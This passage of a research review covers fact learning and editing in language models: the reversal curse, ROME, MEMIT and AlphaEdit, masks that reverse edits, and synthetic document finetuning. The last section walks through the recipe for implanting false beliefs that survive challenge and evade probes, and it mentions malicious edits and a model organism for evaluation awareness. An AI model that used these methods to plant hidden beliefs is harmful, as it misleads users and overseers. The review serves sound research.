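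| Training exercise | Direct questions answered correctly | Questions that apply the fact |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Question and answer | 45–61% | 21–30% |
| Fill in the blank | 21–40% | 8–24% |
| Translation | 12–22% | 9–19% |
| Conversion to JSON | 7–29% | 7–23% |

Most models answered 5–10% of the questions before training, so translating the facts taught them very little. Jan and colleagues attribute this to the depth of understanding each exercise requires. A simpler explanation is that the French sentence, unlike a question, already contains the answer. The model can copy "Ilse Marrow" from the prompt without having to link the name to the bridge in its weights.

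The question-and-answer models also had an advantage because their training had the same format as the test, but their accuracy still fell by about half on questions that required them to apply the facts. They were trained on just one question per fact, so this drop is consistent with O'Neill and colleagues' finding that a single formulation teaches a model to state a fact better than to apply it. Accuracy on direct questions rose with model size, from 38% at 1.5 billion weights to 72% at 72 billion, but question-and-answer training and filling in blanks stayed ahead of the other two exercises at every size.

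### Facts, exact text and style

A model can become more accurate after training without having learned the facts. Besides verbatim and factual memorization, Kirchenbauer and colleagues distinguish stylistic memorization, in which a model picks up the vocabulary and formatting of the training texts but not their content. Their dataset contains invented events, a fact sheet about each, and documents in five styles, such as news articles and blog posts. To test for all three kinds of memorization, researchers can leave single documents, a whole style or whole events out of training and see what the model can still do.

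When the model was trained on the terse fact sheets, its training loss fell almost to zero, while its loss on unseen text began to rise nearly at once. It had memorised the sheets, but this gave the smallest gains on multiple-choice questions. Leaving out every news article or every blog post did little harm, so the model could learn the facts from the remaining styles. The comparison with fact sheets doesn't test wording alone, because the training set had only about 66 sheets and the model therefore saw each one far more often than any longer document.

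After training on two thirds of the events, a Llama model with 8 billion weights improved almost as much on questions about the remaining third, which it had never seen, as on questions about the events in its training text. It may have learned what kind of answer this dataset tends to contain, or the invented events may have overlapped more than the researchers intended. Either way, a rise in accuracy on trained facts can overstate what the model learned about them. Testing it on similar facts that were absent from the training data would show by how much.

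### Latent paraphrasing as a cheaper substitute

Writing paraphrases for every new document takes time and computing resources. Kang, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Paraphrasing*, tried to get the same benefit by disturbing the model's internal states during fine-tuning instead of changing the text. They inserted small networks into a few of the model's early layers, each of which changes a token's internal state h as follows:

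New state = h × [(1 − m) + m × z]

Here z is a list of random numbers whose distribution depends on h, and m is a number between 0 and 1 that controls how strongly z affects the token. The researchers trained the networks to keep m low for names, because disturbing a name could change which fact the sentence expresses.

The networks learn from real paraphrases of a small set of other sentences. For "The capital of the United States is", for example, the method records the internal states that different rewordings produce just before the answer. It then adjusts the networks until their noisy versions of the original sentence have an average and spread similar to those of the recorded states. A developer can then use the same networks to fine-tune the model on new documents without paraphrasing them. Training the networks on only 50 sentences gave a clear benefit.

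These are the shares of answers that matched exactly in a model with 7 billion weights, on three sets of questions:

| Training | SQuAD | StreamingQA | ArchivalQA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original sentences | 66.3% | 82.1% | 62.6% |
| Original sentences and paraphrases | 68.5% | 85.5% | 64.9% |
| Latent paraphrasing | 72.5% | 84.5% | 68.4% |

Latent paraphrasing beat real paraphrases on two of the three sets, and combining the two methods worked better than paraphrases alone. But these conditions were easy, because the training sentences restated the test questions and their answers, such as "The Super Bowl 50 MVP was Von Miller". With Wikipedia articles about films from 2024, latent paraphrasing raised exact matches only from 13.4% to 16.3%.

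Learning the noise may also matter less than the table suggests. In one comparison on StreamingQA, ordinary random noise gave 83.5% exact matches and learned noise gave 84.1%, although learned noise had a larger lead on a measure that gives credit for partly correct answers. Kang and colleagues acknowledge that their method is still less effective than retrieval and may make the model forget some of what it knew. The method best suits someone who must fine-tune on many documents, because it adds little computation. Noise also leaves word order unchanged, and word order matters a great deal.

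### The reversal curse

Many paraphrases of a fact can leave a model completely unable to recall it in the other direction. Berglund and colleagues called this the reversal curse. They fine-tuned GPT-3 models on invented statements such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". For some people, the name always came before the description, and for others the description came first. There were 30 facts of each kind, with 30 paraphrases per fact that all kept the same order. The largest model, with 175 billion weights, gave these results on new wordings:

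| Order in training | Test in the same order | Test in reverse order |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Description, then name | 96.7% | 0.1% |
| Name, then description | 50.0% | 0.0% |

The 50.0% is lower partly because a description is harder to reproduce exactly than a name. As usual, the paraphrases helped the model recall the facts in new wordings, but only in the order in which it had seen them.

Berglund and colleagues tried several ways to get models to reverse statements they were trained on. They added other facts in both orders, so that the model could learn that statements are often reversible. They also changed the training settings, used models of different sizes and families, and enlarged the dataset from about 3,000 to 40,000 examples. None of these changes helped, although a model can easily reverse a statement that is in its prompt.

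The forgotten facts in O'Neill and colleagues' study still had a raised log-probability. Berglund and colleagues fine-tuned twelve GPT-3 models and detected no such increase for reversed facts in any of them. These models therefore don't seem to have a weak version of the reversed fact that better prompting could bring out.

The likely cause is that next-token prediction runs in one direction. Training on the sentence about Barrington makes the description more likely after her name, but it doesn't train the model to make her name more likely after the description. *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (2026) proves a version of this for a simplified model. One block of the model's weight matrix stores the links from the first item to the second, and another would store the reverse links. Training on facts in one order leaves that other block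 at zero, so when the question is reversed, the right answer has no advantage over the wrong ones.

The same problem may affect real facts that most texts state in one order. In 2023, GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but when given the parent's name, it could name the child only 33% of the time. For example, it could name Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer, but could not name her son. This is weaker evidence than the fine-tuning experiment because nobody outside OpenAI knows how often each order appeared in the training data.

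### Attempts to remove the reversal curse

Researchers have since reduced the problem by changing what the model predicts. In *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023), GLM, a model with a different training objective, reached about 80% on a reversal task where Llama scored 0%. Modified fine-tuning raised Llama's accuracy by about 70 points. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained models on each text both forwards and backwards, while keeping names intact. The Tarn Bridge sentence would become something like "Ilse Marrow by designed was Tarn Bridge the". With the same amount of computation, this worked far better on reversal tasks than standard training.

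Coda-Forno and colleagues compared several such objectives in 2026 and found that they succeed only if the training at some point requires the model to predict the entity that normally comes first. They found little sign that the model then has a single representation of the fact that works in both directions. It seems to store the forward and reverse versions separately. This may be why models that can read text in both directions still fail on some reversals, as *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) notes in its review of recent work.

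Changing the training data can also help. A model with 1 billion weights solved a substantial share of reversal tasks when trained with the recipe in the Identity Bridge paper, compared with almost none before.

Another approach leaves the stored facts as they are and lets the model reason before it answers. *Improving Latent Generalization Using Test-time Compute* (2026) describes a model trained to do this on Berglund and colleagues' dataset. Given a description, the model can propose a name and then recall that person's description from the name, which is the direction it learned. It accepts the name if the two descriptions match. This raised accuracy, but the model still did worse than one with the facts in its prompt. The method also depends on the model proposing the right name, which is hard when the description makes that name no more likely than any other.

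A developer who writes the training text can avoid most of this by stating the fact in both orders. "The Tarn Bridge was designed by Ilse Marrow" makes the model predict the designer, and "Ilse Marrow designed the Tarn Bridge" makes it predict the bridge.

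## Editing a fact directly in the weights

The best-known locate-then-edit method is Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), which Meng and colleagues introduced in 2022. It calculates a change to one layer from a single statement of the fact, rather than training on many examples. The calculation is simple enough that one can work out by hand how much of an edit carries over to a reworded prompt.

### Where ROME makes the change

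To find where a model recalls a fact, Meng and colleagues ran GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion weights, on 1,000 statements such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", which should end in "Seattle". They ran each one in three ways:

1. In a clean run, they recorded the model's hidden states.
2. In a corrupted run, they added random noise to the tokens of the subject, which usually made the model lose the answer.
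3. In a restored run, they kept the noise but put back one clean hidden state, then measured how much of the answer's probability returned.

The noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring a single state in a middle layer, at the last token of the subject's name, brought back 8.7 points. Restoring only the output of a feed-forward layer at that token brought back up to 6.6 points, compared with up to 1.6 for attention, the part of the model that moves information between tokens.

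Meng and colleagues concluded that feed-forward layers in the middle of the model retrieve facts about a subject at the last token of its name. Attention in later layers then carries the result to the end of the prompt.

### The key, the value and the update

A feed-forward layer contains two weight matrices. One turns a token's hidden state into a long list of numbers, the key k. The other, W, turns the key into the layer's output, the value v. Meng and colleagues treat W as a memory that holds many pairs of keys and values at once, so that Wk ≈ v for each pair. To change the designer of the Tarn Bridge from Ilse Marrow to Piers Lowe, ROME takes three steps:

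1. **Find the key k\*.** ROME runs the model on texts that end in "the Tarn Bridge" and records the key at the last token. Words before the name affect this key, so the method averages over 50 short openings that the model generates.
2. **Find the new value v\*.** Gradient descent searches for an output that makes the model continue "The Tarn Bridge was designed by" with "Piers Lowe". A penalty keeps the model's predictions after "The Tarn Bridge is a" close to what they were, so that it still treats the bridge as a bridge. The weights don't change in this step.
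3. **Change the matrix.** ROME alters W so that k\* produces exactly v\*, while the outputs for other keys change as little as possible.

The last step has an exact solution:

Ŵ = W + (v\* − Wk\*)(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ / (k\*ᵀC⁻¹k\*)

Here Ŵ is the edited matrix, and C summarises the keys that a sample of Wikipedia text produces. Multiplying by C⁻¹ steers the update away from directions that many ordinary keys share.

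The added part has rank one because it is a column of numbers multiplied by a row of numbers, so each of its rows is a multiple of the same row. *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (2025) shows that this regularity can reveal which layer someone edited, and that the edited matrix can reveal which relation they changed.

Like the facts in the reversal experiments, a ROME edit works in only one direction. The key represents the bridge, so a developer who also wants the model to complete "Piers Lowe designed the" has to make another edit.

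### How much of an edit reaches a reworded prompt

Suppose a reworded prompt produces a different key, k′. Multiplying the edited matrix by k′ gives:

Ŵk′ = Wk′ + s × (v\* − Wk\*)

s = (k\*ᵀC⁻¹k′) / (k\*ᵀC⁻¹k\*)

Wk′ is the layer's output without the edit, and v\* − Wk\* is the shift that the edit should produce. s is the share of that shift that the reworded prompt receives. If k′ equals k\*, s is 1 and the output is v\*. If the numerator is zero, the edit doesn't change the layer's output.

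For a small example, let C be the identity matrix, which drops out of the calculation, and let k\* = (1, 0) and k′ = (0.6, 0.8). Then:

s = (1 × 0.6 + 0 × 0.8) / (1 × 1 + 0 × 0) = 0.6

The reworded prompt gets 60% of the intended shift, which is different from the edit working 60% of the time. Suppose that Lowe's log-probability is 5 below Marrow's before the edit, and that the full shift raises it by 8 relative to Marrow's. On the original prompt, Lowe ends up ahead by 3. If the later layers respond in proportion, Lowe gains only 4.8 on the reworded prompt, and Marrow stays ahead by 0.2. With a full shift of 10, Lowe would gain 6 on the reworded prompt and end up ahead by 1.

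In *Keys to Robust Edits*, Yan, Wang and colleagues (2024) use the numerator of s to measure the similarity of two keys. They derive two requirements for a good edit: the similarity must be high for every way of referring to the subject and low for everything else. A larger shift can make up for low similarity, but it also increases the edit's effect on unrelated prompts.

Not every rewording changes the key. These models read from left to right, so the key at the end of the subject's name depends only on the name and the words before it:

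| Prompt | Key compared with "The Tarn Bridge was designed by" |
| --- | --- |
| The Tarn Bridge was the work of | Identical |
| The Tarn Bridge was not designed by | Identical |
| The designer of the Tarn Bridge was | Different, because other words come before the name |
| The old bridge at Tarn was designed by | Different, because the name itself has changed |

A rewording can fail after the edited layer even when the key is identical. The whole shift is then applied at the subject's last token, but the later layers still have to turn it into an answer, and ROME computes the value using only one phrasing of the relation.

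### MEMIT and AlphaEdit

ROME fails when thousands of edits change the same weights, so MEMIT calculates many edits together and spreads them over several layers. According to *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025), such methods all aim to minimise the error on the new key-value pairs plus a weighted error on a sample of old ones. A new key therefore produces only approximately its intended value.

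AlphaEdit, a later method, restricts the change to the "null space" of the knowledge that should stay the same, meaning the directions orthogonal to the keys for this knowledge. If Δ is the change to the matrix and k₀ is one of these keys, then Δk₀ = 0, so the layer's output for k₀ doesn't change.

Both methods still take the key from the last token of the subject. They reduce damage to other facts, but an edit works on a reworded prompt only if that prompt produces a suitable key.

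### Changing the subject's name

Yan and colleagues tested this dependence on Llama 2 with 7 billion weights, making one CounterFact edit at a time. They counted an edit as successful if the new answer was the most probable. In one example, they changed Slovenia's continent to Antarctica, but the edited model no longer gave the new answer when the prompt called the country "Republic of Slovenia".

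They also tested a remedy called Robust Edit Pathway, or REP. It adds a small network that moves the keys of a subject's other names towards k\*, and a gate that leaves all other keys alone. These are the success rates:

| Test prompt | ROME | MEMIT | ROME with REP |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 100.0% | 99.3% | 100.0% |
| Reworded prompt | 63.8% | 71.9% | 66.9% |
| Rephrased subject, used to train REP | 61.0% | 73.3% | 88.0% |
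| Rephrased subject, new to REP | 62.6% | 73.4% | 75.5% |
| Shuffled subject, used to train REP | 13.0% | 30.0% | 59.9% |
| Shuffled subject, new to REP | 13.7% | 32.0% | 28.7% |
| Unrelated text of 512 tokens added | 89.8% | 92.3% | 91.7% |

ROME's success rate fell by 39 points when the researchers rephrased the subject and by 87 points when they shuffled the tokens of its name. The larger drop matters less in practice, because a shuffled name such as "ia Sloven" no longer refers to anything. Rephrased subjects are a fairer test, since people often refer to the same thing by different names.

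Rephrasing or shuffling the subject changed its key, as the derivation would predict. On a scale where the original key scores 1, most of the new keys scored below 0.4, and some were no closer to the original than a random key. Yet the edit still worked for 61% of rephrased subjects, so ROME's shift is probably often much larger than the original prompt needs.

Different subjects can also have similar keys. The key for "Michael Jordan" closely resembled one from a basketball passage ending in "Kobe", so an edit about one player could affect answers about the other. A developer can't solve both problems just by making the edit stronger or weaker.

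REP helped most with the names it had trained on. It barely improved results for reworded prompts, perhaps because many of these failures happen after the edited layer, where correcting the key can't help. It also lowered specificity from 96.1% to 94.6%. Using it requires supplying alternative names and training the extra network. Yan and colleagues tested it only on single edits, so it's unclear how well many corrections would work together.

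### Choosing a different token, or an exact key

The position of the key matters even when the subject keeps its usual name. In *Everything is Editable*, Deng, Wei and colleagues (2024) made edits at the last token of the question instead of the last token of the subject. ROME's accuracy fell from 77.9% to 44.1% on the original questions and from 68.4% to 23.6% on reworded ones. MEMIT's accuracy on reworded questions fell from 64.3% to 27.1%.

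The key at the end of a question reflects its whole wording, so a rewording probably changes it more. This can't be the only cause, because accuracy also fell on the original questions. The drop in accuracy is a problem for anyone inserting a paragraph, which may have many subjects or no clear one.

It is less clear which layer to edit. Meng and colleagues found that ROME edits carried over to rewordings best when made in the middle layers, which supports their account of where the model recalls facts. But when Deng and colleagues moved MEMIT's edits to different layers, the success rate hardly changed. They argue that knowledge is spread through the network, and propose a method that edits at the end of the input and takes into account whole blocks of the model, including attention.

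At the opposite extreme, Li (2026), in *User as Engram*, stored personal facts in a memory table that requires an exact key match. The table is inside a small language model, which computes an address in it from the last few tokens of the prompt. A stored fact therefore has almost no effect on unrelated text, but it may also have no effect when the prompt is reworded.

Li tested four facts in five phrasings each. With each fact stored under one phrasing, the model answered 50% of the prompts correctly, compared with 100% when all five were stored. The 50% includes the four prompts that used the stored phrasings. On the other 16, the model answered 6 correctly, or 37.5%. The 100% doesn't show that the model could handle a new phrasing, because every test phrasing had been stored.

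The rewordings that worked often ended in the same words as the stored phrasing. A fact stored under "My doctor's name is Dr." also worked for "My GP is Dr.", but one stored under "My favorite spice is" failed for "I love the spice". Jang and colleagues also found that the last words of a prompt mattered for ordinary fine-tuned models. Li's table isn't a feed-forward layer, so the percentages don't carry over to ROME. The trade-off is similar, though, because narrow keys protect other answers but make rewordings fail.

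### Edited models and the word "not"

An edit can also affect a prompt too strongly. "The Tarn Bridge was not designed by" produces the same key as the original prompt because "not" comes after the subject. The edit therefore applies its full shift towards "Piers Lowe", and only the later layers can stop the model from giving his name.

Liu and colleagues tested nine editing methods, including MEMIT and AlphaEdit, on four datasets. In one example, they changed Danielle Darrieux's mother tongue from French to English, then gave the model the prompt "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is not". They also made edits with negated statements, such as that her mother tongue is not English, and tested those with positive prompts. The table shows how often Llama-3-8B-Instruct gave the new answer after 2,000 MEMIT edits:

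| Dataset | Positive edit, positive prompt | Positive edit, negated prompt | Negated edit, positive prompt |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CounterFact | 98.2% | 69.4% | 81.5% |
| zsRE | 95.5% | 87.0% | 83.5% |
| MQuAKE | 96.7% | 60.0% | 79.0% |
| Wiki-Counterfact | 77.5% | 6.2% | 43.6% |

Only the answers in the "positive edit, positive prompt" column are correct. On three of the datasets, the model usually gave the new answer whether or not the edit or the prompt contained "not". AlphaEdit had similar results. Liu and colleagues conclude that editing creates a shortcut from the subject to the new answer, much as an adversarial attack finds a small change to an image that makes a classifier produce a chosen label.

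The paper's claim that all nine methods collapse on all four datasets is too strong, because on Wiki-Counterfact no method gave the new answer to more than 8.2% of negated prompts with this model. Some of the failures on the other datasets may also come from the model's general difficulty with negation. Measuring how often the unedited model completes "is not" with "French" would help test this.

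The results for negated edits are harder to explain in this way. A model that first answered "French" switched to "English" after an edit stating that English was wrong. ROME-style methods search for a value that makes "English" likely after the edited statement, and that search doesn't require the model to use "not" correctly.

Liu and colleagues also asked models to judge whether the edited statements were true. After MEMIT edits to CounterFact facts, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct gave the new answer 93.4% of the time but called only 37.3% of the new statements true. For zsRE, the figures were 96.5% and 48.8%. The correct judgement was always "true", so a general tendency to say "false" would also lower the judgement scores. Still, the pattern is the reverse of what Davidson and colleagues found with fine-tuning, where models could confirm invented facts before they could produce them.

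### The old fact is still in the model

ROME adds a term to one layer's weight matrix and leaves every other layer unchanged. Yan and colleagues therefore describe an edit as a patch that counteracts the old knowledge instead of replacing it. If they are right, it should be possible to remove the patch and get the old answer back.

Holmov, Youssef and colleagues (2026), in *One Mask to Rule Them All*, tested this with a mask, a grid of ones and zeros that switches off selected weights in an edited matrix. They trained a single mask on thousands of different edits so that the old answers became more probable than the new ones. Penalties discouraged it from removing too many weights or changing the model's other behaviour. They then applied the mask to edits it had not trained on:

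| Editing method | Model | Weights switched off in the layer | Unseen edits reversed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ROME | GPT-2 XL | 10.0% | 82% |
| ROME | Llama-3.2, 3 billion weights | 10.0% | 79% |
| ROME | Qwen2.5, 7 billion weights | 15.3% | 68% |
| MEMIT | GPT-2 XL | 4.5% | 74% |
| MEMIT | Llama-3.2, 3 billion weights | 8.8% | 78% |
| MEMIT | Qwen2.5, 7 billion weights | 7.9% | 70% |

Without the mask, the edited models preferred the old answer in at most 7.2% of cases. The tests used 1,700 facts for ROME and 1,000 for MEMIT. A single mask used for every edit can hardly contain all the old answers, so most of them must still have been in the remaining weights. This is good evidence that the edits suppressed the old facts without erasing them. However, the unseen edits involved the same ten relations as the training edits, and the researchers did not test AlphaEdit.

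Holmov and colleagues also studied how the suppression works. In GPT-2 XL, ROME increased the edited layer's contribution to the answer to about 35 times its normal strength. Attention in later layers then gave this signal too much weight, while the later feed-forward layers behaved much as before. The model gave the false answers an average probability of 0.87 after editing, compared with 0.045 for the true answers before it. The effect in Llama-3.2 was similar but much weaker.

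When the researchers kept the mask active while making new ROME edits, the success rate fell from 98% to 38%. They conclude that ROME needs the weights that the mask switches off. This is plausible, but switching off a tenth of a layer's weights could disrupt editing even if ROME didn't need those particular weights.

The mask can repair some of the general damage from editing. Perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts ordinary text, rose from 17.8 to 44.5 after ROME edits to GPT-2 XL, then fell to 25.7 with the mask. But for MEMIT edits to Llama-3.2, the mask raised perplexity from 10.8 to 12.5.

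If an edit outweighs the old fact without erasing it, a rewording that weakens the edit's effect could bring the old answer back. Replacing a person's address with a false one therefore may not remove the real address from the model.

### Ordinary fine-tuning as an editor

Specialised editing methods became popular partly because simple fine-tuning often changed unrelated facts. Gangadhar and Stratos (2024), in *Model Editing by Standard Fine-Tuning*, argue that better training data can fix most of this. They fine-tuned GPT-J on 10,000 CounterFact edits at once with LoRA, adding one change at a time:

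| Method | Efficacy | Paraphrase score | Specificity | Overall score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Simple fine-tuning | 79.6% | 58.5% | 36.8% | 52.8% |
| Training only on the answer tokens | 97.1% | 62.1% | 34.7% | 54.3% |
| Adding 15 "paraphrases" per edit | 100.0% | 92.5% | 38.0% | 63.7% |
| Adding 20 unrelated facts per edit | 98.8% | 93.6% | 72.0% | 86.5% |
| MEMIT, for comparison | 98.9% | 88.6% | 73.7% | 85.8% |

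Adding "paraphrases" to the training data raised the paraphrase score by 30 points but did little for specificity. Adding facts that should stay the same then nearly doubled specificity.

Gangadhar and Stratos made their "paraphrases" by putting random words from the unedited model in front of the original sentence, without rewording the fact, as in "The present invention relates. The mother tongue of Danielle Darrieux is English." This still improved results on actual rewordings, perhaps because the model could no longer link the answer to one exact sequence from the start of the text. ROME uses random openings for a similar purpose when it calculates a key. But Gangadhar and Stratos's experiment doesn't show what true paraphrases would add, and CounterFact's rule for success is lenient.

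Fine-tuning also made the model write repetitive text. Its fluency score fell from 622 to 352, compared with 620 after editing with MEMIT. Adding a little training on Wikipedia text raised fluency to 609 and lowered the overall score only from 86.5% to 84.8%.

For single edits to GPT-2 XL, ROME still beat fine-tuning on CounterFact, with an overall score of 89.2% against 83.1%, but fine-tuning did better on zsRE. Gangadhar and Stratos raised the overall score for 10,000 edits to GPT-J to 91.1% by fine-tuning only three early layers. A form of fine-tuning also did best when Yang and colleagues let edited models answer normally. Specialised editing methods therefore have no clear general advantage in robustness to rewording, though they need far less training data than the 360,000 examples Gangadhar and Stratos used for their 10,000 edits.

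### Does later fine-tuning erase an edit?

Developers often fine-tune a model for a new task after correcting its facts. Cheng, Youssef and colleagues (2026), in *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Edits?*, compared 254 combinations of models, editing methods, numbers of edits and fine-tuning methods. Most of the fine-tuning data consisted of commonsense questions that had nothing to do with the edited facts. These are the efficacy scores for 1,000 zsRE edits:

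| Model | Editing method | Before fine-tuning | After LoRA | After full fine-tuning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-J | MEMIT | 99.1% | 84.5% | 98.7% |
| GPT-J | AlphaEdit | 99.3% | 84.7% | 99.0% |
| GPT-2 XL | MEMIT | 77.9% | 43.5% | 81.2% |
| GPT-2 XL | AlphaEdit | 93.1% | 54.5% | 24.7% |
| Llama 2 | MEMIT | 51.4% | 46.5% | 10.2% |
| Llama 2 | AlphaEdit | 93.2% | 50.5% | 24.4% |

Fine-tuning usually weakened the edits, but the amount varied widely. Full fine-tuning hardly affected GPT-J's edits but removed most of Llama 2's. Some of the apparent loss may come from a change in how the model answers, since the fine-tuning data was mostly multiple-choice questions, while zsRE requires the model to produce the right words.

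AlphaEdit's edits tended to be more fragile than MEMIT's. To protect other knowledge, AlphaEdit stores edits in directions that ordinary inputs barely use. Cheng and colleagues suggest that this makes the edits more fragile, because later training can change those directions without increasing its own loss.

When fine-tuning removes an edit, the model does not always return to the old fact. One edit changed the city where Laurent Cars worked from Paris to Philadelphia, but after fine-tuning the model answered London. Some edits that had failed at first began to work after fine-tuning, possibly because it removed other edits that had interfered with them. In a small number of examples, edits seemed to survive more often when the new answer was a common word, such as "English" or "piano", than when it was a rare one.

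The researchers also tried fine-tuning only some of Llama 2's layers after making 1,000 AlphaEdit edits to CounterFact facts. Training only the edited layers reduced efficacy to 57.8% and the paraphrase score from 95.8% to 61.0%. Training only the other layers reduced efficacy to 60.3% and the paraphrase score to 54.4%. They report that training all layers did less damage, leaving efficacy at 90.6%. But in their main results for the same model, editing method and number of edits, efficacy was only 48.6% to 56.9% after training all layers, so it's doubtful that limiting the layers makes much difference.

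Developers can't rely on freezing the edited layers to preserve an edit during fine-tuning, or on ordinary fine-tuning to remove a malicious one. In both cases, they need to test the edited facts again after fine-tuning, with reworded prompts as well as the original one.

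## Implanting a belief with synthetic documents

ROME and its successors start from a single sentence, but a developer may want a model to accept a whole story and act on it. Synthetic document finetuning (SDF) finetunes a model on thousands of machine-written documents that treat a claim as true. Wang, Griffin and colleagues (2025) described the method in *Modifying LLM Beliefs with Synthetic Document Finetuning* and tested it on false claims. They say a model believes a claim if it behaves consistently with that claim in a wide range of contexts, which leaves open whether models have beliefs in any deeper sense.

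### From one claim to 40,000 documents

Suppose a developer wants a model to treat Piers Lowe, not Ilse Marrow, as the designer of the Tarn Bridge. Another language model does most of the writing, in these steps:

1. **Describe a world in which the claim is true.** The description might say that Lowe won a competition to design the bridge and that an early guidebook credited Marrow by mistake.
2. **Pick out the key facts.** These summarise what the trained model should believe.
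3. **List types of document that could mention each fact.** Examples are obituaries, engineering textbooks and council minutes.
4. **Turn each type into specific ideas.** One idea might be an obituary of a mason who worked from Lowe's drawings.
5. **Write several documents for each idea.** The writing model sees the full description each time, so that the documents agree with one another.
6. **Criticise and revise each document.** This removes contradictions and leftovers such as "[Name Here]".
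7. **Fine-tune the target model on the documents.** It learns to predict their tokens, as in pretraining.

*A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) used 11 key facts, 75 document types per fact and 40 ideas per type, for a total of 33,000 ideas, and generated between one and ten documents for each idea. Wang and colleagues usually trained on 40,000 documents per claim. Slocum and colleagues used the same number, at about 500 tokens each, or 20 million tokens in total. Generating them cost about $80 per claim.

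The mason's obituary adds people, events and consequences that a paraphrase of "The Tarn Bridge was designed by Piers Lowe" would not, so SDF documents are closer to Lee and colleagues' auxiliary views. The extra detail also helps when a false claim clashes with other knowledge. For example, if gravity followed an inverse cube law, a reader might wonder whether the year would still be the same length, and the description can include the answer.

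Wang and colleagues first reported that the revision step made a large difference. They corrected this in June 2025, because the model writing the first drafts had not received the description due to a bug. With the bug fixed, revision helped only modestly. Slocum and colleagues later found that documents worked better when they agreed with the description and stated the claim directly, and that realism mattered much less. Replacing fictional experts and institutions with famous real ones made no difference.

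### Prompting, AlphaEdit and SDF compared

Slocum and colleagues compared three ways of implanting 24 false claims in Llama 3.3, a model with 70 billion weights. For prompting, they had Claude write 20 persuasive system prompts (standing instructions that the model sees before the user's question) for each claim and kept the best one. For AlphaEdit, they split the description of each claim into single-sentence statements and edited those into the model. For SDF, they trained the model on 40,000 synthetic documents and an equal number of ordinary web pages.

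The claims ranged from plausible news to obvious nonsense:

| Kind of claim | Number | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Event after the model's training data ends | 5 | The US dropped its April 2025 tariff plan within days |
| Event before the data ends | 5 | Kansas voters removed abortion protections in August 2022 |
| Subtle technical falsehood | 5 | Roman concrete absorbs methane and repairs itself |
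| Egregious falsehood | 9 | Gravity follows an inverse cube law |

The first tests measured generality, or whether the model uses a claim without being asked about it. One false claim was that bakers should bake cakes at 450 °F instead of 350 °F. The researchers asked the model to write code for a smart oven and to estimate a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on how quickly its ovens wear out. Prompting and SDF both did well on such tests, but less well on the practical tasks when the claims were egregious. AlphaEdit did poorly, often teaching the model one aspect of a claim but not a coherent story.

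Beliefs implanted by prompting did not hold up when the researchers challenged the model. In one test, they told the model that it had just been fine-tuned on something false and should answer from first principles. The SDF model still said that the Kansas amendment had passed by 52% to 48%, while the prompted and AlphaEdit models correctly said that it had failed. SDF beliefs also mostly survived a four-turn debate with another model, except for some egregious claims. The model trained on the gravity claim used the inverse cube law to solve physics problems, but identified the law as false when asked to criticise a text about it.

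In a separate test, longer reasoning didn't help Qwen3-32B, a reasoning model, recover the truth. Letting it think for up to about 1,200 tokens had almost no effect on its answers, and it switched between the false and true versions in at most 10% of its reasoning traces.

A simulated web search that returned a full description of the true facts was much more effective, substantially reducing the model's belief in the false claim. But a search result supporting the false claim had a similarly strong effect on the original model, which suggests that the models are swayed by detailed documents in general. An implanted belief may therefore not last long in an assistant that can search the web.

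The third set of tests applied probes to the model's internal activations, as Allen-Zhu and Li did with their biographies. A probe trained on ordinary true and false statements usually classified claims implanted by prompting or SDF as true, except for the most egregious ones. Slocum and colleagues then ran a harder test, implanting 20 true and 20 false claims in a model with 8 billion weights. They trained new probes to distinguish true claims from false ones, including implanted claims, and tested each probe on a claim it had not seen. These probes detected most of the false claims but missed all the SDF claims about events after the training data ended and three of the five about earlier events.

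The probes' ability to detect implanted false claims doesn't prove that the model disbelieves them. The synthetic documents used words such as "surprising" much more often than ordinary web text, and the probes may have picked up on this. Including implanted true claims only partly controls for this difference in wording.

Two features of the behavioural tests make the results look stronger. The researchers chose surprising real events from after the training cutoff, so the original model already found many of the false versions more plausible than the true ones. The judging model also skipped answers that revealed no clear belief, so an answer that completed the task without using the false claim could be excluded instead of lowering the score.

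### Amount and variety of text

In the comparison with AlphaEdit, the data differed as well as the method. AlphaEdit used short sentences linking a subject to a new answer, while SDF used 20 million tokens of varied text. To narrow this gap, Slocum and colleagues gave AlphaEdit many rewrites of each sentence, but its results did not consistently improve. This makes it less likely that AlphaEdit just needed more edits. However, the rewrites were still isolated sentences, so SDF's advantage may come partly from its richer text.

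AlphaEdit is also poorly suited to stories. "The amendment passed by 52%–48%" doesn't identify the amendment, but adding its name, place and date makes the subject longer and the key noisier. SDF doesn't require a subject that is both short and specific.

Slocum and colleagues tested the effect of variety more cleanly by keeping the method and the number of documents (40,000) fixed while varying how many different prompts they used to generate the documents. The least varied set contained only paraphrases of the description. These worked about as well as varied documents when the researchers asked the model directly about the claim, but varied documents did much better on tests that required the model to apply the claim or reason from it.

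This fits an earlier result from Wang and colleagues, who trained one model on a million tokens of rephrased descriptions and another on a million tokens of documents. The two models did about equally well at choosing between the true and false descriptions when shown both. That test doesn't require the model to apply the claim to a new situation, so it can miss the main benefit of variety. O'Neill and colleagues found a similar pattern with only 24 examples per fact.

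The implanted claims usually took hold with between 2,000 and 10,000 documents of about 500 tokens each, or 1 to 5 million tokens in total. Adding more documents continued to help with egregious claims and harder tests.

Many of these documents can be repeats if the claim is plausible. The researchers held the number of training steps fixed and replaced 40,000 different documents with 2,000 that the model saw many times. This worked as well for plausible claims but less well for egregious ones. For example, the share of open-ended answers agreeing that code reviewers skip anything under an "ignore below" comment fell from 80% to 50%.

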